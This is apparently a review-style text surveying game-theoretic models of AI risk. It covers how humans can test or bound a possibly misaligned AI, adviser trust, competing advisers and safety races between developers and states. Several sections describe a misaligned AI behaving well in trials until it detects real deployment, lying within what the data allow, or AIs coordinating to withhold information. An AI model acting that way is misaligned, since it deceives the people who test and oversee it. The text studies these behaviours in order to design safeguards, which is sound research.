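| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Individual models also varied much less than people did. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among the humans. Every Claude Opus 5 record fit one of the same two patterns. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but 52% of its records fit none of the eleven patterns.

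These policies need not reflect stable goals. Pham and colleagues gave models one of six descriptions of an executive's appetite for risk. The share of Unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the most daring description than with the most cautious one. A prior for a language model's type therefore has to depend on both the model and its prompt.

The choices also do not show that a model understands the race. When the researchers tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model with these weaknesses might choose Unsafe because it is willing to take the risk or because it has miscalculated the risk.

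## Delegating a decision to an AI that may be misaligned

A human may have to decide whether to give an AI system a task without being able to tell its goals from its behaviour. In a common model of this decision, the AI has one of two types. An aligned AI wants what the human wants, and a misaligned AI wants something that conflicts with it. The AI knows its own type, but the human has only a prior over the two types. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), the human gains if she deploys the AI and it acts well, loses if she deploys it and it acts badly, and gets 0 if she doesn't deploy it. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the human. A misaligned AI gains by acting badly and loses by acting well.

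### Trials and the cost of behaving well

Small trials can fail to expose a misaligned AI, just as small loans could fail to expose a patient exploiter in the sharing game. Suppose the human deploys the AI only if it behaves well in 20 trials. A misaligned AI that could gain 1 by misbehaving in a trial and 100 by misbehaving after deployment behaves well in all 20, so the human learns nothing about its alignment.

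Trials with 6 at stake would separate the types, since a misaligned AI would lose 120 by passing all 20 and an aligned one would lose nothing. But the human would have to know roughly how much a misaligned AI could gain from deployment and put something valuable at risk in the trials.

Simulated trials avoid that risk, but they fail if the AI can recognise them, because a misaligned AI that cares only about real outcomes gives up nothing by behaving well in a simulation. Chen and colleagues propose making tests look the same as the real task and preventing the AI from remembering earlier episodes. Any episode might then be the AI's only chance to act on its own goal, so a misaligned AI might give up that chance by behaving well, while an aligned AI gives up nothing. Some misaligned AIs fail the tests, and those that pass still behave well some of the time after deployment because they don't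 know that the tests are over.

If the human can commit in advance to a rule for deployment, she can get as close as she likes to the best achievable result by running enough tests. To choose the rule, she must know how much a misaligned AI gains from acting badly compared with what it loses by acting well. The AI must also be unable to tell tests from deployment, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues show that tests can still screen out misaligned AIs that get noisy hints about whether they are being tested. But *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case where more tests don't help. If some real tasks contain decisive evidence that they are real, a misaligned AI can pass any number of tests by behaving well until it sees such evidence.

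### Limiting what the AI can see

The human can also limit the possible damage without finding out the AI's type. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who must decide which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of patients benefit, but not which ones.

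The designer picks an extra attribute of the patients, such as a detail of their medical history, without knowing how it relates to the treatment. The AI knows the relationship and reports how likely patients with and without the attribute are to benefit. The designer then treats each group whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. A misaligned AI can lie, but its figures must average to the known share of patients who benefit, or the designer would detect the lie.

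In one example, 40% of patients benefit from treatment and 40% have the attribute. In both the best and worst cases, the patients who benefit are exactly those with the attribute. In the best case, the AI reports this, so the designer treats only them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody with the attribute benefits and that two thirds of the others do, which agrees with the data because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom benefits, and gets −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0, since treating everybody yields 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

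An attribute that only 10% of patients have would limit the harm a misaligned AI could do. The AI could still get these patients treated when none of them benefits, a loss of 0.1. But it could not get the other 90% treated, because even if they included everyone who benefits, their chance of benefiting would be 0.4/0.9 = 44%, which is below one half. This limit no longer holds once 20% of patients have the attribute, because the AI could then report a chance of 0.4/0.8 = 50% for the other 80%.

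Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer's best choice in this example is always one of three points, which they call trust, hedge and distrust, or a lottery between them.

| Choice | Patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer weights the worst case by α, the probability that the AI is misaligned. Trust is then worth 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α, and the hedge is worth 0.2 − 0.4α. Trust is best when α is below 1/3, the hedge when α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust when α is above 1/2.

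There is no separate hedge point when fewer than a third of patients benefit, because a misaligned AI then can't get the larger group treated even at the trust point. Every gain in the best case brings an equal loss in the worst case. A designer who maximises the weighted average therefore trusts the AI fully when α is below 1/2 and ignores it when α is above 1/2. A designer with a firm limit on harm might still choose a rare attribute. If 30% of patients benefit and the designer can accept mistreating at most 10%, the attribute should single out no more than 10%.

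This protection works only if the designer has reliable past data. For a new treatment with no track record, the AI could report that the treatment benefits everyone in the 90% who lack the rare attribute. In the original example, the worst case would then be −0.3 instead of −0.1.

The best case also assumes that the attribute is perfectly informative. If it is useless, an aligned AI adds nothing, but a misaligned one can still tell the same lie. The lie leads the designer to treat 60% of patients, of whom 40% benefit, for a payoff of 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12. A designer who doubts that the attribute is informative should therefore stop trusting the AI at a lower α than the formulas give.

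The model includes only AIs that are fully aligned or fully opposed to the designer. A fully opposed AI is the worst case, so preparing for it also covers partial misalignment, but the designer may then reject a useful system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats both alignment and capability as uncertain. It weighs an AI's misalignment against its accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it), so an imperfectly aligned AI can still be worth using.

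### Quotas and one-sided information

In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) replace the AI's report with a quota. The designer fixes what share of each group to treat, and the AI picks the patients. If 40% of patients benefit and the quota is 40%, the worst case is −0.4 instead of −0.6, because the AI can no longer get 60% of patients treated.

The designer can also restrict how informative the AI's data are. In an example from the revised version, 4/9 of patients benefit and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted data, no quota does better than ignoring the AI. Suppose instead that the data can prove that a patient will benefit but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. With a quota of 1/6, an aligned AI picks only patients who benefit, which yields 1/6. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick patients with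 a 1/3 chance of benefiting, which yields −1/18. The weighted average is 3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36, so the AI is worth using even though it is probably misaligned.

This result requires the designer to know how strong the evidence in the data could be, though not what the data show. If the data could in fact identify patients who are certain not to benefit, the worst case would be −1/6 and the average −1/24.

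When there are several groups of patients, a designer who becomes more worried about misalignment should first stop relying on the AI for groups where past data nearly settle the decision, such as an age group in which only 10% benefit. The AI remains useful longest for groups in which about half of the patients benefit.

### Advice the human cannot check

A person who asks an AI for advice often has no past data to check it against. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the adviser reports its information truthfully with a known probability and otherwise says whatever would hurt her most.

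Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false. The adviser knows which it is, and the human has to state a probability and loses the square of her error. If the adviser is truthful with probability 0.8, the human does best by treating "certainly true" as 80%. Her expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, compared with 0.25 if she ignores the adviser and says 50%.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best cautious rule always uses what they call a trust region. The human accepts reports inside this region and replaces more extreme reports with a belief on its boundary. This limits how far a misaligned adviser can shift her belief.

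If a question has only two possible answers, an adviser with a less than 50% chance of being aligned can't help a human who guards against the worst case. With more possible answers, a much less reliable adviser can help. If a prize is in one of ten boxes and the adviser has a 20% chance of being truthful, following the advice wins 20% of the time and guessing wins 10%.

The human needs to know the probability that the adviser is aligned, but not what a misaligned adviser wants. If she assumes a probability of 0.8 in the true-or-false example and the correct figure is 0.4, her expected loss in the worst case is 0.4, so she would have done better to ignore the adviser. She may not be able to learn the correct figure from a record of good advice on minor questions, for the same reason that she may not be able to learn it from small trials.

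### Advice as persuasion

A human who knows how the AI decides what to tell her can draw more precise conclusions from its advice. Economists study this case as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a policy for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the policy updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies this to a user who guesses a string of bits and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the string and wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. Suppose the string is a single bit, which is 1 with probability 0.3. The AI says "1" whenever the bit is 1, and 3/7 of the time when it is 0. After hearing "1", the user thinks both values are equally likely, and in the model she follows the advice when she is indifferent. She therefore guesses 1 in 60% of cases. She is right 70% of the time, exactly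 as often as if she had always guessed 0 without advice.

With several independent bits, the AI can do the same for each, so the user again gains nothing. When bits are correlated, evidence about one can also be evidence about another, which can prevent the AI from persuading her on every bit as fully as it could if each were the only one.

Yachbes and Tardos use this to limit the user's gain. Let n be the number of bits, P the expected number of 1s in the string, S the expected number of times she guesses 1, and R her expected score. For each bit, a correct guess and a guess of 1 can both occur only if the bit is 1, so

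R + S ≤ n + P

Without advice, her score is R₀ = n + P − M, where M is the number of 1-guesses the AI could get if it could persuade her on each bit separately. Her gain R − R₀ is therefore at most M − S, the amount by which the AI falls short of M.

To limit this shortfall, Yachbes and Tardos consider a rule in which the AI draws a second string from the prior and shows the user both strings without saying which is real. She considers them equally likely, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. This brings S at least halfway from P to M, and the AI's best rule must do at least as well. The user's gain is therefore at most (M − P)/2 = (n − R₀)/2, half the errors she would expect to make alone. Someone who expects to get 70 of 100 bits right alone can expect to get at most 85 right with advice. Since anyone can expect to get at least half the bits right alone, advice can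 multiply the user's expected score by at most 3/2.

The AI's advice can add at most this much, and it may add nothing. This limit assumes that when several rules are equally good for the AI, it chooses the one best for the user. Yachbes and Tardos found a six-bit case where the score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, so the highest possible factor is between that and 1.5.

A user who doesn't know the AI's rule can do worse with its advice than without it. In the one-bit example, the AI could say "1" every time, and a user who believed it would be right 30% of the time instead of 70%.

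### Competition among misaligned advisers

Several AI advisers can help the user more than one can, even if all of them are misaligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a weighted combination of the AIs' payoffs, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's payoff plus or minus a constant.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug, and each AI's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug she prescribes, the average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The 0.1 is the same for both drugs, so the average ranks them by the patient's benefit, as the doctor does.

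If the doctor were about to prescribe the worse drug, the AIs' average payoff would be lower than if she prescribed the better one, so at least one AI would gain if she switched. If that AI can persuade her by revealing what it knows, it will, so the worse prescription can't be part of an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to her best action, she does just as well with the misaligned AIs in every equilibrium. In another version, she evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the one that helps her most. She then does nearly as well as she could with a perfectly aligned AI, even if such an AI could not always lead her to the best action.

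Collina and colleagues also tested whether their condition is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the AIs' judgements matched the user's much better than any single AI's did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. However, rewordings of one prompt may produce errors that offset each other, so the tests provide little evidence about biases that different developers' systems share.

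The user needs the AIs' biases to offset one another, even if no single AI shares her goals. If the doctor could also recommend exercise, both AIs might favour a prescription because neither sponsor profits from exercise. The average payoff would then include an extra 0.1 for any drug and nothing for exercise, and no other weighting would remove the bias towards drugs. The user must also know the rule each AI follows in its conversations, which is hard to learn when the AI's goals are unknown. The equilibrium argument covers only one AI changing its behaviour at a time, so AIs that coordinate might still keep information from her.

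## Safety races in which each developer knows only its own capability

Competition between AI developers may put everyone at risk, because a developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to neglect safety. Developers often don't know how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this competition as a game in which a team's type is its capability.

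### Capability minus safety

Each of n teams has a random capability, with all values from 0 to µ equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team could gain by neglecting safety.

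The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If there are two teams and neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is ε · es/µ. But the team's AI is now more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e).

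If each team knows only its own capability x, a strategy assigns a safety level s to every x. A team wins only if its rival is weaker, which has probability x/µ, so a team that lowers its safety by ε loses ε · x/µ in expected payoff. It gains ε · es/(µ(1 − s′)), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Dividing by 1 − s′ makes the gain larger because stronger teams choose more safety, which brings the teams' scores closer together. The gain and loss are equal for every x when s = x/(1 + e).

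If all capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage Δ matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the weaker team would need a safety level below s − Δ. It prefers winning that way to losing only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e and still wins.

The table gives the general formulas, which cap safety at 1, and the risk for two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1.

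| What each team knows | Equilibrium safety with n teams | Disaster risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 25% |
| Its own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 52% |

Teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.75 in this example. A team that knows its own capability chooses 0.75 only if it has the highest possible capability, and less otherwise. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.15. It wins only 20% of the time, so it rarely faces the danger it adds by choosing a low safety level.

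Learning the rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. A team with a capability of 1.2 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.9, it lowers its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it learns that its rival's capability is only 0.1, it can choose full safety and still win.

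Armstrong and colleagues' formulas only partly support their conclusion that information increases the danger. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing something, but whether private or public information is safer depends on the parameters. With µ = 4 and e = 1, the risk is 8% when capabilities are private and 23% when they are public. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, it is 56% when they are private and 42% when they are public.

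When µ is large, the risk is higher with public information than with private information. If capabilities are private, the risk is high only when the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak. If capabilities are public, the risk is high whenever the teams' capabilities are close, and the probability of this falls more slowly as µ grows.

Armstrong and colleagues justified the case of complete ignorance by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers that regularly test their own models are no longer completely ignorant, so the practical choice is whether to model capability as private or public information.

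### When the stronger team can lose

The weaker team in this model never wins in equilibrium. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, consider this unrealistic because research involves luck. In their version, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, two states with scores kᵢ and kⱼ compete, and state i wins with probability

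exp(m · kᵢ) / (exp(m · kᵢ) + exp(m · kⱼ))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is random. At m = 5, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time, and at m = 50 it wins 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Close races are safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If two states know they are equally capable, lowering safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4 and the risk of disaster by ε/2, so both choose safety s = 2/(em), or full safety if this exceeds 1. With e = 0.9, the risk of disaster is 100% in a fully decisive race, 56% at m = 5, and zero once m is below about 2.2.

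But luck can make an uneven race more dangerous. If one state is ahead by 1 and both know it, a fully decisive race carries no risk, since the leader can choose full safety and still win. At m = 5, the leader still chooses full safety, but the trailing state has some chance of winning and chooses a safety level of only 0.34. That state wins 16% of the time, so the overall risk is about 10%.

Disclosure leads rivals that learn they are far apart to compete less, but it leads rivals that learn they are close to give up safety for a small advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that, for µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is riskier overall when m is below 6 and public information is riskier when m is above 6. As m falls, rivals that know they are close become much more careful, while states that know only that they themselves are weak change their behaviour more slowly.

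A race at m = 6 is already quite decisive, since a state that gives up half a unit of safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%. But 6 isn't a general threshold, because other values of µ and e would change the comparison between private and public information. At the values used here, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both in a fully decisive race.

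Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, it learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40. Accurate public information might have prevented this race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 provided information that had the opposite effect. It showed the United States that it had underestimated a close rival, and Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme higher priority.

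The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it. In the model, public information is always true, but Khrushchev had publicly exaggerated Soviet missile production.

### Changing the other assumptions

Both models assume that every team knows how capability is distributed. When capabilities are private, a team doesn't need to know µ, since its safety level x/(1 + e) doesn't depend on it, but it does need to know how common strong rivals are. Suppose that in the two-team example with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, both teams believe the chance of a rival being weaker than x is (x/µ)². They then think a rival has a 25% chance of being in the lower half of the range, when the true figure is 50%. Each team chooses a safety level of x/3 instead of x/2, and the risk rises from 50% to 67%, compared with 52% when capabilities are public. Disclosure can therefore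 reduce risk even in a fully decisive race if developers overestimate one another.

The models also assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Halving this reduction would have the same effect as doubling µ. In the two-team example, the risk would fall to 15% with private information and 30% with public information, but disclosure would become relatively more harmful.

The loser of a race can also cause a disaster, for example by testing an unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend on both states, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it chooses less safety. In a fully decisive race with no information about capabilities, µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk of disaster rises from 20% when only the winner's safety matters to 56% when both states' safety matters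 equally. The risk also rises in their model when information about capabilities is private or public.

A disaster could be far worse than losing. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C, where C can be greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C to zero.

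Suppose the two states are equally capable, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a decisiveness equivalent to m = 10. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give three possibilities:

- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above 8.9, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does.

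At m = 5, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. The finding that less decisive races are safer therefore still holds, but equally capable rivals need not race. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the difference in their capabilities. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, they conjecture that doubt about this difference would make a pause easier, but they don't derive this. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect of doubt could depend on how decisive the race is.

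More competitors usually increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect building artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. With private information, however, more competitors can reduce the danger. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

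In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs as choosing their speed instead of their level of safety. Each of three identical labs devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, and slower progress gives safety research more time. In the main scenario, each lab chooses a share of 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning only half as much, the share falls to 8% and the probability to 49%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the advantage of arriving early to produce the 50% share.

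In Gan's model, slowing down increases the risk if safety knowledge doesn't grow during the extra time, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

In all these models, each player chooses once. In a real race, a developer can react to its rival, and decisiveness can change. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the uncertainty was much smaller and the race more dangerous. When developers choose repeatedly, they can also use information about each other to make their own restraint depend on what they see others do. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

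### Publishing capabilities

A developer could make a race safer or more dangerous by publishing its capabilities. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively favour disclosure while progress is still uncertain, but they warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. The case for disclosure is stronger when rivals are far apart in capability or overestimate each other, and weaker when they are close and a small lead would settle the race. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine how decisive the AI race is, because that depends on how much a research lead improves a developer's chance of winning.

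Rivals can use a developer's published test results to judge how far ahead it is, and its published research findings to catch up. In Gan's model, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. They would slow to the pace they would choose together, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Real publication is slower and less complete, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals that could use the findings. Partial publication might even increase the risk if it narrowed the gap between rivals without removing the reward for winning.

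Developers could also reduce enmity before they disclose anything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers a pledge by all firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose they pledge half, and each firm considers a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then effectively falls to 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the risk in the two-team example with public capabilities falls from 52% to 32%. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, though the pledge works only if firms trust the winner to pay.

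A developer can tell its regulator about its capability before its rivals find out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could first tell auditors and regulators which model family an internal system belongs to, and publish this after a short delay. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent audits but, as Gan notes, doesn't require companies to publish the results. Confidential reports would let a regulator see how fast capabilities were advancing without close rivals learning that they were close. But a developer that wrongly believed it was behind would still have the same reason to neglect safety.

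## Trust, monitoring and signals of restraint between rival developers

A developer may know how capable its rival is and still not know what the rival intends. If it fears that the rival will press ahead whatever happens, it has a reason to press ahead too. The rival can reason the same way, so a small doubt on each side can lead to a race that neither wants.

### How a few committed armers can make everyone arm

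*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this happens with two governments that each decide whether to build a new weapon. A government's type is its cost of building, which only it knows. Suppose all costs from 0 to 8 are equally likely. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one side builds, it gains 0.08, minus its cost of building, and the other loses 10. A government with a cost below 0.08 builds whatever its opponent does, but only 1% of governments have costs that low. The rest would prefer that neither side built.

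A government that expects its opponent to build with probability p will build if its own cost is below 0.08 + 9.92p. Since p is at least 0.01, the 2.2% of governments with costs below 0.18 will build. Each side can work this out, so p is at least 0.022, which raises the cut-off to 0.30 and the share that builds to 3.8%. Each step adds more governments than the one before. After twelve further steps every government builds, and this is the only equilibrium.

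The chain reaches everyone if F(c) · d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with costs below c and d is the loss from being the only unarmed side. A government that expects all lower-cost types to build then always prefers building to risking that loss. If 1% of governments had costs below 0.08 and the rest had costs between 1 and 8, the chain would stop immediately, because a 1% risk justifies building only at costs below 0.18. The chain also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knew that one government's cost was above 0.18, that government could safely hold back, and its opponent would too unless the opponent's own cost was below 0.08.

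Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments exchange messages that cost nothing and bind nobody, which economists call cheap talk. Every government wants its opponent not to build, so one might expect them all to send the same peaceful message. But there is an equilibrium in which the messages carry information. With the numbers above, it divides governments into three groups:

- The very tough, with costs below 1.12 (14% of governments), say "Dove" and then build.
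- The fairly tough, with costs from 1.12 to 1.58 (6%), say "Hawk". They build unless the opponent also says "Hawk".
- The normal, with costs above 1.58 (80%), say "Dove". They build only if the opponent says "Hawk".

Fairly tough governments care most about matching their opponent, and saying "Hawk" lets them know for certain what the opponent will do. The other two groups care more about keeping the opponent unarmed, which saying "Dove" does better. Once the fairly tough governments have said "Hawk", few of those that say "Dove" have costs just below those of the normal group, so the chain stops. The probability that neither side builds rises from 0 to about 65%, and it approaches 100% as the committed type becomes rarer.

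A normal government still has a 14% chance of meeting a very tough one that also says "Dove". No informative equilibrium can remove this danger, because a government determined to build gains nothing by admitting it. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the 1935 naval agreement with Britain, which Hitler signed but did not intend to keep. Talk is useless if being the only armed side is so valuable that most types would build anyway.

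### When news of a stop travels slowly

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study why two firms with this preference might still not slow down.

Each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops for good. In the paper's main numerical example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that ends all profits can strike, with a hazard rate of 1. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and both keep the profits they have reached. Firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. The model doesn't fix a unit of time, but it is easiest to follow in years. A disaster would then come after one year of racing on average.

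If both firms stop now, each gets a payoff of 1/0.1 = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 times. When firms see each other's decisions instantly and know that both are rational, they stop at once. A firm that stops can count on its rival to follow, because a rival that carried on alone would increase its profits at a rate of 0.5 while risking the loss of them all at a rate of 1.

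Now suppose that news of a stop arrives at rate w, so the average delay is 1/w years. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profits to its rival and is still exposed to disaster. Suppose also that the rival may be a type that never stops. Stopping is then worth only 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74. The committed type here is hostile, unlike the friendly type in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a small chance of facing it helped players cooperate.

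Rational firms can stop in two ways, and each requires a certain amount of trust. Let ℓ be the odds that the rival is rational, which is the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it isn't.

The firms may plan to stop together on a known date. A firm is then tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is rational, this is worth W(w) = (0.1 + w) / (0.1(w + 0.6)) instead of 10. If the rival never stops, carrying on saves the firm 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. The firm therefore keeps to the plan only if

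ℓ · (10 − W(w)) ≥ 0.44

Alternatively, one firm may stop first and hope that its rival follows when the news arrives. Against a rational rival, this is worth S(w) = 0.74 + 9.26w/(w + 1.35). It beats racing forever if

ℓ · (S(w) − 1.18) ≥ 0.44

At w = 0.5, an average delay of two years, the first condition holds when the rival has at least an 8.7% chance of being rational, and the second when that chance is at least 17.4%. Below 8.7% (low trust), in every equilibrium rational firms race until disaster strikes. Between the two thresholds (medium trust), stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, since neither firm would stop first. Above 17.4% (high trust), a firm would rather stop first than race forever, which limits the probability of endless racing. If the boundary between medium and high trust is at odds of ℓ′, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at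 most (ℓ′/ℓ)², which is about 4% at even odds.

As news gets faster, matters can get worse before they improve. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09 (a probability of about 8%). The table gives a firm's expected payoffs at three news speeds. The first two payoff columns assume that a rational rival stops today, and the last two assume that it stops only after learning that the firm has stopped.

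| Speed of news (w) | Stop today as planned | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

At w = 0.3, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would take more than three years on average, and a disaster would probably come first, so the firm does better to stop as planned. At w = 1, proof comes soon enough to make waiting the better choice. But the rival reasons in the same way, so both firms wait and neither stops. Joint stopping is no longer an equilibrium above about w = 0.43. Stopping before the rival does becomes worthwhile only at about w = 1.79, when a rational rival would find out and follow within seven months on average. Between these two values, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

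The harmful range matters only when news is slow and trust is very low. If news took a month on average, a 5% chance that the rival was rational would be enough to make stopping first worthwhile. However, firms need much more trust to stop when the technology is less dangerous, because they lose less by racing. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1 and w = 0.5, firms race in every equilibrium unless the chance of a rational rival is at least 38%.

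The results also depend on the danger ending when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if existing systems remained dangerous, the growth rate of the risk, rather than its level, would restrain firms. Firms that already faced a high permanent risk would have less future profit to protect, so they might race for longer.

### Signals that an aggressive state can copy

A firm or state could try to increase its rival's trust before anyone has to stop. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States were close to gaining a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcomes indefinitely. Other states might start a preventive war if they expected the United States to use that power to threaten their survival. The United States would therefore want to show that it is a restrained type, not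 an aggressive one. A private assurance is cheap talk, so Patell and Guest look at signals that require the sender to give something up.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow their specifications |
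| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding of that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party |

Suppose a preventive war would lower the United States' payoff by 10, and an aggressive United States would gain 100 from using its advantage. A restrained type would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive type would accept up to 110, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100. An aggressive type would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained type would, so a sunk cost can't separate the two types. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

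Tying hands, or making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, can work only if the penalty is at least 100. If it is smaller, an aggressive type still gains by making the promise and breaking it. With a large enough penalty, both types make the promise and keep it, so other states can rely on it without knowing which type they face.

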